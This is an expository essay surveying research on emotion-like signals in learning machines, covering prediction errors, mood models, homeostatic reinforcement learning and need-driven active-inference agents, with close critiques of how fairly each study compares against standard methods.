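Suppose a delivery robot moves from a corridor it values at 5 to a lobby it values at 8, and receives no reward for the move. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the corridor rises to 5.22. If the corridor had led to a stairwell it valued at 4, the error would have been −1.4 and the value of the corridor would have fallen to 4.86. Either way, the robot improves its estimate of the corridor before it has delivered anything.

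### Whether a prediction error is already affect

This error is positive when things go better than the agent predicted and negative when they go worse. It comes in degrees and changes what the agent does later, so it counts as affect in the widest sense. Some researchers also give it emotion names. In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of 52 papers, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) include their own earlier proposal that a positive error is joy, a negative error is distress and the anticipation of a negative error is fear.

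According to Li and colleagues, the AI researcher Yann LeCun equates a machine's emotions with a built-in cost signal and a trained "critic" that predicts outcomes, and concludes that autonomous agents will inevitably have emotions. If that is all "emotion" means, his conclusion follows from the definition, and Sloman's charge of triviality applies.

Rolls's theory fits prediction errors fairly well. *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion* traces frustration to the absence of an expected reward, and relief to the absence of an expected punishment. But a prediction error alone is not enough to tell emotions apart in this theory. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* also distinguishes them by which reward is at stake, whether the same thing predicts both reward and punishment, and whether the animal can do anything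 about the situation.

Appraisal theorists would object that a reward prediction error of −1.4 contains no information about its cause. A person whose parcel fails to arrive might be angry if a neighbour stole it but disappointed if snow blocked the road. As Moerland and colleagues summarise the theory, anger requires someone responsible and some sense of power over the situation.

A prediction error also lasts only one step, although its effect on the stored value persists. In the basic rule, it doesn't change what the robot looks at or which past episodes it recalls. *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity* adds that emotions change which actions people consider. In its example, a woman who feels ashamed after an argument drops her plan to watch television and thinks only about ways to stop feeling ashamed.

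An engineer could supply several of these missing features by averaging the errors over time and letting the average influence attention, memory or planning. The result would be closer to a mood or an emotion, but the system would not necessarily learn better.

### Emotions as parts of a learning algorithm

Emanuel and Eldar (2023), in *Emotions as computations*, argue that different emotions carry out different parts of the work of learning and choosing:

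| What the agent has to do | Emotions |
|---|---|
| Evaluate an outcome | Pleasure and pain |
| Learn to predict outcomes | Happiness and sadness |
| Use outcomes to guide its own actions | Frustration and content |
| Use outcomes to guide the actions of others | Anger and gratitude |
| Plan to bring about an uncertain outcome | Desire and hope |
| Plan to avoid an uncertain outcome | Fear and anxiety |

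This answers part of the objection from appraisal. Frustration and anger can both follow a bad result, but frustration concerns how one should change one's own behaviour, while anger concerns how someone else should change theirs. A robot that works alone would have little use for anger, but one that negotiates with other robots might use something like it to discourage them from cheating.

The table can't show that a machine needs emotions, though, because under its definitions any agent that learns to predict outcomes would have something like happiness. The claim is more substantive for people, because researchers can check whether human happiness rises and falls as the proposed computation predicts.

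### The happiness equation

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, made such a check. They scanned the brains of 26 people who chose 150 times between a certain amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, people moved a slider to report how happy they were. The researchers fitted this equation to the ratings, with separate weights for each person:

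happiness = baseline + sum over past choices of [fadingᵏ × (a × certain reward + b × expected value of gamble + c × prediction error)]

Here *k* is the number of choices since the event. The certain reward is zero if the person gambled, and the other two terms are zero if they did not. All three weights were positive on average, and *c* was larger than *b*.

Suppose *b* is 3 and *c* is 6 (made-up weights, in points of happiness per pound). A gamble with an even chance of £2 or nothing has an expected value of £1. Winning is £1 better than expected, so it adds 3 + 6 = 9 points. Losing is £1 worse than expected, so it changes happiness by 3 − 6 = −3 points. If the chance of winning had been 90%, the same £2 would have added only 3 × 1.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 6.6 points. With the average fading factor of 0.61, only about 8% of the effect remains after five more choices.

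On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in each person's happiness ratings. People finished with about £8.50 more than they started with but were no happier, as one would expect if happiness depends on recent surprises and not on total winnings. The same pattern appeared in a phone version of the game with 18,420 players. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a preregistered 2021 replication that mostly confirmed the results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* fitted a version of the equation to four more datasets and explained 47% to 69% of the variation.

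None of these experiments required people to learn anything, since the game displayed the odds. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. People had to learn which car won more often, but the prize for each car was random and shown in advance, so its size gave no information about the next race. They used both the odds and the prizes to choose, but their happiness depended more on how surprising their car's win or loss was than on how the prize compared with what they could expect. This ties happiness more closely to learning but doesn't show that happiness improves it, because happiness could track learning without affecting it.

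A newer test makes the role of surprise less certain. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, gave 163 volunteers a lottery, a quiz or a set of puzzles and asked them to rate their mood on every trial. Mood correlated slightly more with recent outcomes than with prediction errors, and the best-fitting model had no term for expectations. This may be partly because the researchers could calculate expectations exactly only in the lottery. In the puzzles, for example, they had to rely on people's reports of their confidence.

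### Mood as momentum

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood estimates whether rewards are rising or falling, and makes each new reward seem better or worse accordingly. This could help people and animals learn by correcting a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. An animal that learns the value of each fruit tree separately has to discover a good season one tree at a time, even though rain that helps one tree probably helps them all.

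A simple version of the idea, with numbers chosen for illustration, has three rules:

surprise = fruit found + mood − fruit expected

new expectation = old expectation + ½ × surprise

new mood = old mood + ¼ × (surprise − old mood)

Suppose every tree used to bear 10 fruits and now bears 14. The animal starts in a neutral mood and visits five trees once each:

| Tree | Mood on arrival | Surprise | Fruit expected next time | Same, without mood |
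|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 12 |

By the fifth tree, the moody animal learns the correct number in a single visit. Mood would help in the same way if fruit became scarcer on every tree, or if a small increase now meant that a bigger one was coming. But the method is imprecise, and at a sixth tree the animal would overshoot and expect 14.5 fruits.

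Mood leads to wrong expectations when its cause is unrelated to the rewards that follow. Suppose a person has just won a raffle and starts playing a slot machine in a mood of 4. The machine pays exactly 10 every time, and the person correctly expects 10 at first. By the same rules, the person expects 13.25 after three plays. The payouts then keep falling short of the inflated expectation, and after the eighth play the person's mood has turned slightly negative, although the machine still pays 10.

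Eldar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played another set with similar odds. Among people who had described themselves as emotionally unstable, the winners later preferred the machines they had played after the win, and the losers preferred those they had played before the loss. The researchers suggest that a stronger or longer-lasting bias like this could contribute to depression and bipolar disorder, because a bad mood makes outcomes seem worse, which worsens the mood.

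They also argue that moods are so common and powerful that they must have given our ancestors a significant advantage. This argument is weaker than the one about fruit trees, because a common trait can be a by-product of something useful.

Eldar's theory depends on mood changing how good outcomes seem, the effect that Carrillo and colleagues found hardest to measure. Their best-fitting model included this effect, but they could not recover it accurately from simulated data in which its size was known. Among the real volunteers, the average effect was no different from zero. The tasks involved no explicit learning and no lasting change in rewards, so they did not test whether mood helps people adapt to such a change. Carrillo's group has also proposed that mood tracks the average reward minus costs, rather than whether rewards are rising. If so, a long run of steady success should keep people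 in a good mood, whereas under Eldar's theory the mood should fade once expectations catch up.

An engineer who knew that the trees shared a season would not need either kind of mood, because a program could store one estimate for the season and use it to update its estimates for every tree at once, including trees it had not visited. Eldar and colleagues recognise that mood only approximates this. Its advantage is that the animal doesn't have to work out how many shared causes there are or which trees each one affects. The case for an artificial mood is therefore strongest where identifying those causes is impractical for the agent.

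### Emotion signals in artificial learners

The idea of using affect to improve machine learning is fairly old. MIT Media Lab's *Affective-Cognitive Framework for Machine Learning and Decision Making* attributed the "slow, brittle, and awkward" behaviour of most learning programs to models that left affect out. In the work that Moerland and colleagues surveyed, some emotion signals added to a learner's reward, some became part of the state from which it chose actions, and others adjusted its learning rate or how much it explored. *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* describes one such method, in which an agent compares its recent rewards with its long-term average. The agent sticks to what works while it is doing well and explores when things get worse.

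Most of the surveyed papers aimed to improve learning, and many reported that agents with emotions earned more reward, learned faster or had fewer collisions than agents without them. The benefits sometimes came with drawbacks. For example, a simulated robot by Lee-Johnson and colleagues hit fewer obstacles but took longer to arrive.

However, these results give little evidence of how emotional agents compare with well-tuned standard ones. Most researchers built their own small test worlds, and Moerland and colleagues found no case of one group reproducing another's test. In two well-known lines of work, by Sequeira and colleagues and by Marinier and Laird, the emotional agents also had an estimate of their distance from the goal, which the ordinary agents lacked. That extra information alone could explain their advantage.

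The survey presents a robot by Williams and colleagues as its most promising example. They trained two internal signals to improve the robot's navigation and named them only after seeing what they did. They called one "happy" because it responded to progress and control and made the robot faster, and the other "fear" because it responded to pain and novelty and slowed the robot down. This is better evidence than a label that a programmer chose beforehand, because training had kept the signals for their usefulness. It shows that useful signals can resemble emotions, but it does not show that a navigation system without them would do worse after equally careful training.

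Much recent work that combines emotion with reinforcement learning does not address whether an agent needs emotion-like processes to learn. *RLVER* (2025) and *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) reward a chatbot when a simulated user feels better, so the emotion is the user's. *Grounding Insight* (2026) uses an affect signal to explain a learning agent to people. *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines* derives an agent's emotions from its rewards and predicted values, mainly to produce emotions people can recognise. Other agents learn from internal needs such as energy.

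Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, gives a learner signals called curiosity, confidence and stress. Stress is a running average of the agent's bad surprises, so it outlasts each one, as a mood does. It raises the learning rate:

learning rate = base rate × (1 + 5 × tanh(stress))

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, so stress can multiply the learning rate by at most six. Tiwari tested the agent on a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. After 500 attempts, gravity suddenly tripled and the pole became twice as heavy. The stressed agent recovered in about 45 attempts, while a standard algorithm called PPO never recovered.

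This comparison was far from equal. PPO's learning rate had been shrinking on a fixed schedule and was down to 0.00001 by the time gravity changed. Stress raised the other agent's rate to 0.0018, 180 times PPO's. Tiwari tuned the strength of the emotional signals but mentions no similar tuning of PPO.

Switching off only the effect of stress also made the emotional agent fail. By Tiwari's formula, that version would have kept a learning rate of 0.0003, so the result suggests that the agent needed a higher rate, but it doesn't show that the agent needed stress to set it. Stress stayed high after the agent recovered, which kept the learning rate near its maximum, so an ordinary agent with a constant rate of 0.0018 might have done just as well. Comparing the two would show whether the stress signal was useful.

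People also learn faster when conditions keep changing. In Blain and Rutledge's experiment, the average learning rate was 0.16 when the same car stayed the favourite and 0.47 when the favourite switched every 20 races. But the number of past races that affected people's happiness stayed about the same. People may therefore adjust their learning rate by some means other than mood.

Exploration raises the same problem of fair comparison. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) describes a path-planning method in which a signal based on regret controls how quickly an agent stops trying random actions, and reports more efficient learning. Engineers normally choose a schedule for reducing random actions by trial and error, and a poor schedule is easy to beat. The gain would be convincing only if the ordinary schedule was tuned as much as the regret signal.

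In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) return to Simon's problem of ranking goals. They first train a controller that can act on any mixture of three objectives: achievement, energy and safety. A second network, rewarded only for a higher goal such as long-term survival, then learns which mixture to use in each situation. It can learn, for example, to put energy first and turn to achievement once there is no more energy to collect. They do not program it to seek energy when energy is low.

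The learned priorities worked better than fixed priorities and hand-written rules. They also persisted over time, which makes them somewhat more like emotions. These results are good evidence that an agent with several goals should be able to reorder them. They are not yet evidence for an emotional design over a standard one, because an ordinary learner can also behave differently when its energy is low if its inputs include its energy level. Liu and colleagues' mathematics shows that their agent can at best match an ideal learner without the two-part structure, since the second network can choose only among behaviours that the controller already knows. Any advantage would have to come from easier or faster training, which could be tested by giving both designs the same amount of training and tuning.

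The gains in these studies may be real, but none of the comparisons shows that an emotion signal beats an equally well-tuned standard method. Moerland and colleagues complained that every group used its own tests, and eight years later Li and colleagues found that the field still had no agreed benchmarks for comparing affect mechanisms across tasks.

### Memory that stores emotion

Emotion also affects what people remember, and some engineers have copied this. Li and colleagues describe a memory network called Affective GWR (for "grow when required"). An ordinary GWR network stores typical examples and adds a new one when an input differs enough from those it already has. Affective GWR also stores each example's position on two emotional dimensions. It compares an input with the stored examples first by content and then by emotion, and uses both results to determine whether to update an example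 or add one.

The affective network scored 51.1% on one dataset, where versions without affect scored 46.1%, and 89.3% on another, where they scored 80.0%. It also remained stable when new data arrived in batches, while the accuracy of an ordinary version dropped sharply.

But the task was to recognise people's emotions, so information about emotion was obviously relevant. The result doesn't show that emotional memory would help a robot with other tasks, such as remembering where it left its tools. To find out, researchers would have to test the network on a task with no emotional content and give the ordinary version an equally rich description of each input. Li and colleagues also mention a language model that retrieves memories partly by their emotional similarity to a question. This raised its accuracy from 37.5% to 50% on a test of personality types, where emotion is again likely to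 be relevant.

### Sutskever on emotions and value functions

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, connected emotion with value functions in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025). He recalled reading about a man with brain damage who felt no emotion. The man could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions may modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution has built in.

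The suggestion was partly about how companies train AI models. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps on a problem and learn nothing until its solution is scored. A value function can signal much earlier that the model is on the wrong track, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows before the game ends that something went wrong. If the value function indicates after 1,000 steps that an approach is hopeless, the model can immediately learn to avoid the decision that led there.

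Sutskever also thought that human emotions might be useful because they are simple. A simple signal works tolerably well in many more conditions than a complex one, though a complex one can be very good in the conditions that shaped it. But simple signals can fail too. Sutskever gave the example of hunger, which guides people badly when food is abundant.

One reply to the interview questioned what the patient's case shows, because the damage might have reduced his emotions without removing them, and might have harmed his thinking directly. Both objections have some support in the research on Damasio's patients. The reply's third objection was that emotions are not simple, since most people would struggle to explain how shame differs from guilt, or jealousy from envy.

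Sutskever could accept much of this last point. Recognising that a situation is shameful may require a detailed understanding of other people, even if the resulting signal does little more than prompt the person to stop. In that case, an engineer could add a signal for shame with one line of code and still not know how to make a machine recognise when to use it.

Sutskever said that anything a model can do with a value function, it can also do without one, only more slowly. He was therefore suggesting that a value function is useful, not that machines need emotions, although a large enough difference in speed could determine whether training is affordable. He considered it a more fundamental problem that models generalise much worse than people. A value function would not automatically solve this. A model that has learned to judge half-finished proofs may be unable to tell whether a business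 deal is going well, and if it trained on a confident but wrong judgement, it would learn the wrong lesson sooner.

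## Agents with internal needs, and whether these make them more robust

A value function predicts reward, but it doesn't determine what should count as reward. In most learning machines, an engineer decides that. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have a goal of its own, to keep itself going. Living things do this through homeostasis. They propose machines that do something similar, drawing on robots with soft, flexible bodies, and predict that these machines would work better across a range of environments.

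The proposal rests on the claim, made by Man, Damasio and Neven in *Need is All You Need* (2022), that sensory data become meaningful when they are connected to keeping the sensing system intact. An animal whose body reaches 45 °C is probably dying, while a weather station that records the same temperature has nothing at stake.

Even if this is true, it may have little bearing on performance. The station's reading means a great deal to a forecaster, and a forecasting program can use it correctly without being at risk from the weather. If "meaningful" means "connected to the system's own survival", the claim is true by definition. The prediction that needs make a machine work better is more interesting, because experiments could show it to be false.

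### Reward as relief from a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned bodily need into a formula for reward. The animal has a desired level for each internal variable. Its drive measures how far it is from those levels, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

drive = (sum over all needs of |desired level − actual level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

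reward = drive before − drive after

The constants *n* and *m* set how steeply drive rises with distance. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the distance. Suppose the desired energy level is 10 and a meal adds 3:

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (hungry) | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 (slightly hungry) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 (full) | 0 | 9 | −9 |

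The meal punishes a full animal because it pushes energy past the desired level. It also rewards a hungry animal less if the animal is equally short of water. The meal then reduces its drive from 50.9 to 37.1, so the reward is 13.8 instead of 27. This fits experiments in which one need suppresses interest in another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

Scheutz's hunger signal also compared an actual level with a desired one, but it pushed the agent straight towards food. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the comparison produces a reward, so the agent can learn any behaviour that relieves the need, including precautions. They simulated an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol that lowered their body temperature. A cue came before each injection, and over eight days the animals learned to counteract the drop. When the cue came without the alcohol on the ninth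 day, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned to take the same precaution because doing so kept its temperature closer to the desired level.

The formula also rules out one way of cheating. A robot that earned a fixed reward for charging could run its battery down on purpose in order to charge again. Under Keramati and Gutkin's rule, letting energy fall from 10 to 7 costs 9 points. Refilling it one step later earns 9, which a discount of 0.9 reduces to 8.1, so the robot loses 0.9 overall. In general,

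total discounted reward = initial drive − (1 − discount) × discounted sum of later drives

Keramati and Gutkin proved that collecting as much reward as possible is equivalent to staying as close as possible to the desired levels, but only if the agent discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the reward gained by returning to those levels would exactly cancel the reward lost by moving away, so the agent would have no reason to avoid large swings along the way.

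Their simulated agents also learned to avoid extreme states without experiencing them. One agent started 30 units from its desired level and moved one unit at a time. In a million steps, it was never more than 40 units from that level, because each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment and the agent learned to turn back. This would protect a robot from slowly running out of power but not from falling down a staircase, because the robot would receive no small punishments as it approached the edge.

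Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, have since applied this kind of reward to agents with deep neural networks. But an engineer still has to choose the desired levels, so the goal is the machine's own only in that it concerns the machine's state. Man and colleagues similarly object that earlier "homeostatic" neural networks were designed to keep certain numbers within a range, but would have run just as well if the numbers had left it.

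### A classifier whose guesses change how it learns

Man and colleagues made a neural network's ability to learn depend on the images of handwritten digits it was classifying. They compare the network to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and also needs to drink one or the other to stay suitably alert. The digits 5 to 9 act like coffee and raise the network's learning rate, while 0 to 4 act like beer and lower it. If the rate is too low, the network is stuck with outdated knowledge, and if it is too high, the network overreacts to each image.

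The network starts with a learning rate of 0.005. In the procedure that Man and colleagues print, it then works as follows:

1. The network guesses the digit in each image and learns from the correct label. It keeps the latest 100 images and labels in memory.
2. Once every 100 images, it uses its current guess to propose a new learning rate. The proposal is 0.0005 higher if the guess is 5 or more and 0.0005 lower otherwise.
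3. It simulates two copies of itself. One trains on the memories at the proposed rate and the other trains on them at the current rate.
4. Both copies classify the memories again. The network adopts the proposed rate only if the copy that used it gets more of them right.

Suppose the network recognises a 7, so it tests a learning rate of 0.0055. If the copy with that rate gets 81 of the 100 memories right and the other copy gets 78, the network "ingests" the digit and its learning rate goes up. If the scores are reversed, it rejects the digit and the rate stays at 0.005.

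To test how well the network adapted, the researchers repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels. After a swap of 0 and 9, for example, the network had to label every picture of a 0 as "nine" and every picture of a 9 as "zero". The fastest schedule had 500 swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images), or one every 100 images. At that rate, about nine of the ten digits will have been swapped at least once after 1,000 images.

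Man and colleagues ran the test 20 times with this network, with one whose learning rate stayed constant and with one whose rate drifted at random. When the labels never changed, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly worse, and the gap stayed small up to about ten swaps per epoch. At 500 swaps, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to that of guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The random network's results varied widely from run to run. The researchers found the same pattern with a second set of images, which showed clothing.

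Both datasets consist of small, simple images, and the networks saw the same images repeatedly, so only the labels changed. Man and colleagues also did not compare their network with Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically. They argue that such methods carry over outdated information from before a swap. This is a reason to expect Adam to struggle, but it would need to be tested.

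### Vulnerability or self-tuning

Man and colleagues attribute the benefit to vulnerability. They argue that a network may damage its own ability to learn when it misreads a digit, so it has an incentive to read digits correctly.

The published procedure gives this explanation little support. A person who mistakes beer for coffee still gets drowsy, but a network that mistakes a 2 for a 7 gets the effect of a 7, because its learning rate changes according to its guess and not the true digit. The change also takes effect only if it has just helped one of the copies. A wrong guess may therefore make the network try the less useful direction and miss a chance to adjust, but it cannot cause a harmful change.

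Most of the benefit probably comes from the test on recent memories. The guess only determines whether the network tries a higher or a lower learning rate. Half the digits lead to each choice, so choosing at random would produce a similar mix of proposals. The comparison with the random network doesn't show whether the guess matters, because that network's learning rate changed without any test. There was no comparison with a network that chooses the direction at random and then runs the test. If such a network did as well as the homeostatic one, the gain would come from self-tuning, and the digits' supposed effects on the network would be irrelevant.

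Two other comparisons would be useful. One is with a constant rate well above 0.005, which might cope with 500 swaps per epoch but would probably do worse when the labels stayed the same. The other would give the other networks as much computation as the homeostatic network, following Scheutz's rule of comparing designs that use equal resources. For every 100 images the homeostatic network learns from, its two copies train on another 200, so it needs about three times as much training.

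### Confidence in meeting one's needs

An agent can also adjust its learning rate with nothing at risk. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) bases valence on free energy, roughly how badly an agent's observations fit its model of the world. Valence is positive when free energy is falling and negative when it is rising. If free energy goes from 5 to 8 and then to 6, valence is first −3 and then +2, although the fit is still worse than at the start. Negative valence raises the learning rate, so the agent learns faster when its expectations are increasingly wrong.

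Free energy comes from the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, as does active inference, a theory of how agents perceive and act. In active inference, the agent's model includes the observations it prefers, such as signals of a full stomach. The agent gives each possible plan a score, called expected free energy, which is lower if the plan should lead to preferred observations. It then chooses between plans with the probability

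probability of a plan ∝ e^(−confidence × score)

Suppose one plan scores 1 and another scores 2. The agent picks the better plan 73% of the time when its confidence is 1 and 95% of the time when its confidence is 3.

Hesp and colleagues (2021) derive valence from changes in an agent's confidence in its plans, according to *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026). On this account, things feel good when the agent is becoming surer of its plans. Deane (2022) argues that affective feelings use estimates of this kind of confidence to steer an organism towards the goals it can most easily achieve in its current situation, and concludes that machines with general intelligence of the level and kind found in animals will probably need something similar.

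Knowing which goals are achievable is clearly useful, but Deane's argument faces the same difficulty as Pessoa's. It starts from a theory of how brains work, and a machine might identify achievable goals in some other way. For example, a robot could record its success rate for each type of task and choose the tasks it usually completes. The words "level and kind" also make the conclusion easier to defend, because they exclude machines with a different kind of intelligence.

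Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, apply these ideas to an agent that has to meet three competing needs to stay "alive" in a simple virtual world. They argue that affect helps an animal when instinct fails. Automatic breathing, for example, normally keeps an animal supplied with oxygen, but not in a burning building. An animal that can register whether each thing it tries makes the suffocation better or worse can try something else before it dies.

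Such an agent also has to decide which need to act on first. Solms and colleagues give the example of a lecturer with a full bladder, who notices it only when the lecture ends, unless the need becomes too acute to ignore. Their agent prioritizes the need for which acting now will most increase its confidence that it will survive. Which need that is depends on its other needs and on the opportunities nearby. The agent then checks whether its plan is working as expected, while fixed routines handle the other needs.

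Solms and colleagues insist that needs cannot simply be added up, because an agent that did this could try to make up for a lack of oxygen by cooling down. This is a good objection to a plain sum, but a weaker one to Keramati and Gutkin's formula, in which large shortfalls count for disproportionately more. With the constants used above, two needs each 4 units off produce a drive of 22.6, while a single need 8 units off produces 64. Solms and colleagues accept that their agent also has to reduce everything to one score when it compares plans.

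Timmer's (2024) master's thesis, *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation*, had already shown that a program can rank needs in roughly this way. It simulated a tiny creature that had to balance its need for food against its preferred temperature. The creature adjusted how much weight it gave each signal, including when noise disturbed first one sensor and then the other. Timmer wanted to find out whether Solms's theory could be put into a working model, and did not set out to test whether that model would outperform a simpler way of ranking needs.

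### Survival in a small foraging world

The case study by Solms and colleagues reports no experiment, but the same research group has measured how well related agents survive. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) put agents on a grid of 36 squares with food and water. The agents died if they ran out of either. They also had a need to breathe, which became more urgent in water but could not kill them.

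The agents could not sense their needs perfectly. An "even" version received the correct reading for each internal signal 65% of the time. An "attentive" version had the same total accuracy, but received the correct reading 90% of the time for whichever need it believed was most urgent and 57% of the time for the others. The attentive agents survived 41.4% of trials, compared with 19.9% for the even agents. Agents that sensed their least urgent need most accurately did worse than both. An agent that knew exactly how its world worked survived about 66% of trials, so the attentive agents closed nearly half the gap between the even agents and that one.

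The simulations also show that sensing a need more accurately gives it more influence over what the agent does. When the researchers kept the sharper readings but hid the change from the part of the agent that compares plans, survival on a set of easy layouts dropped by 20 percentage points, about half the benefit of sharper sensing. An agent that expects unreliable hunger readings predicts similar readings whether it eats or not, so the two plans get similar scores. If it expects accurate readings, eating stands out as the better plan.

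On easy layouts, where hunger was usually the main problem, agents that always sensed hunger most accurately did as well as those that kept switching which need they sensed best. Switching was better by 23.5 percentage points when hunger and thirst took turns as the main problem. An engineer therefore has a reason to let the agent decide unless they know which need will cause trouble, in which case they can use a fixed rule.

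In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, the group separated sensing a need more accurately from wanting relief more strongly. All three needs could now kill the agent. Drinking relieved thirst but put the agent under water, where it lost oxygen twice as fast as it could recover it on land. The agents survived for the following average shares of a 120-step trial:

| | Ordinary preferences | Stronger preference for what the agent lacks |
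|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy for all needs | 56% | 67% |
| Greater accuracy for the most urgent need | 83% | 94% |

The improvement from stronger preferences alone was so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero. The 11 layouts also came from an earlier task, where Grimbly and colleagues had chosen them to separate agents that respond to urgency from agents that do not. They therefore ran a second experiment on 72 new layouts, chosen without looking at how the agents performed. Sharper sensing still helped, but by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with 27 on the original layouts. Stronger preferences helped by 8 points on average. The main prediction was that stronger preferences would help on difficult layouts, but the researchers found almost no effect there.

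Agents with stronger preferences also stayed further from death, so they experienced fewer states of their own bodies and learned less about the ones they rarely entered. They learned slightly more about the states they did visit than other agents did. But if a fault pushed such an agent into a severe shortage it had never experienced, it would have learned little about how to interpret its internal signals there.

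These experiments support the idea that an agent should prioritize its most urgent need. They do not test Hesp and colleagues' proposal that valence is a change in confidence about plans, because the confidence number in the formula for choosing plans had the same fixed value for every agent.

### A signal of relief without the relief

Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would also share a well-known weakness of animals, which is that they can be drawn to things that don't meet their needs. For example, zebrafish that have received cocaine in one part of a tank spend more time there, although cocaine meets none of their nutritional needs. Many scientists take this as evidence that the fish feel pleasure. At a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers who study animal and artificial consciousness voted this kind of test the most convincing single test of consciousness in a non-human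 agent.

Solms and colleagues argue that the artificial agent would do the same thing if it met signals that had previously come with relief but no longer did. It would infer that it had a chance to meet one of its needs, give that need priority and keep returning to the place. Eventually the need would become so great that the agent discovered its mistake. Solms and colleagues present this as a prediction and do not report testing it.

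If the prediction is correct, it shows how an agent with needs can go wrong. Keramati and Gutkin describe a similar problem in animals, which use a food's taste and smell to estimate how much it will help them before they have digested it. Animals work for saccharin because it tastes as if it contains energy, although it contains none. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only if such estimates are right on average. A robot that judged its charge from the click of the charging connector could make the same mistake and stay on a dead charger. Measuring the battery directly would prevent this, but it would not help with needs that are harder to measure, such as those caused by slow wear in a joint.

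The claim about consciousness is separate from the question of how long the agents survive on the grid. Solms and colleagues admit that passing the test would not establish that the agent feels anything, since an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor could pass too. They base their case on how the agent works. It has no direct access to its body or the world, so it has to infer its own state and is uncertain about it. The states it infers are good or bad for the agent, differ in kind and compete for priority. In their view, to be in such a state is to have a feeling. A critic could accept this whole description and still deny that the agent experiences anything.

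### When the surroundings change

A robust agent keeps working in conditions its designers did not prepare it for. The homeostatic classifier passed one such test, coping with rapid label changes that a network with a constant learning rate could not handle. It did less well when conditions became calm again. Man and colleagues alternated "stormy" periods of many label swaps with calm ones, and found that the network raised its learning rate in the storms but hardly lowered it afterwards, which may have made it less accurate in the calm periods. The rate may have stayed high because of the test on memories, in which each copy trains on the same 100 images that it then has to classify. This favours a rate that fits recent images quickly, even if that rate makes the network worse at recognising others.

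Grimbly and colleagues tested their foraging agents with food that could turn to poison just as an agent reached it. When this happened 2% of the time, the attentive agents survived 55.7% of trials and the agents with even accuracy survived 22.2%. At 10%, nearly all of both kinds died, with survival rates of 8.4% and 4.3%. Sensing hunger accurately helps an agent decide when to look for food, but not predict which food is about to become poisonous. It may increase the danger, because agents that look for food more often encounter more poison.

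Need-based attention helped much more when the agents were slow to revise their first assumptions about what their internal signals meant. With very rigid assumptions, the attentive agents survived about 90% of the later trials on three easy layouts, while the agents with even accuracy survived none. This is good evidence that need-based attention makes agents more robust to a poor starting model, although only in a tiny simulated world.

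All these experiments compared the agents with needs mainly against weakened or rearranged versions of themselves. To find out whether their way of handling needs is better than the usual one, researchers could compare them with an ordinary reinforcement learner that has its energy and water levels among its inputs and earns reward by Keramati and Gutkin's formula. To find out whether a machine should have needs at all, they would have to compare them with a machine that has none, such as a delivery robot that earns reward only for deliveries and follows a fixed instruction to charge at 20%. That instruction works until the battery ages and 20% is no longer enough to reach the charger. A robot that learned from its own shortages should then start charging earlier, but so should one programmed to measure how quickly the battery drains and update the threshold.

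## Emotion representations in language models

The agents with internal needs operated in worlds of a few dozen squares. Large language models, which are trained to predict text and then to act as assistants, do much harder things without any designed affect. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that the startup's system found the proof on the third day of a run. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's own models now write most of the company's code, while engineers increasingly direct and review the work.

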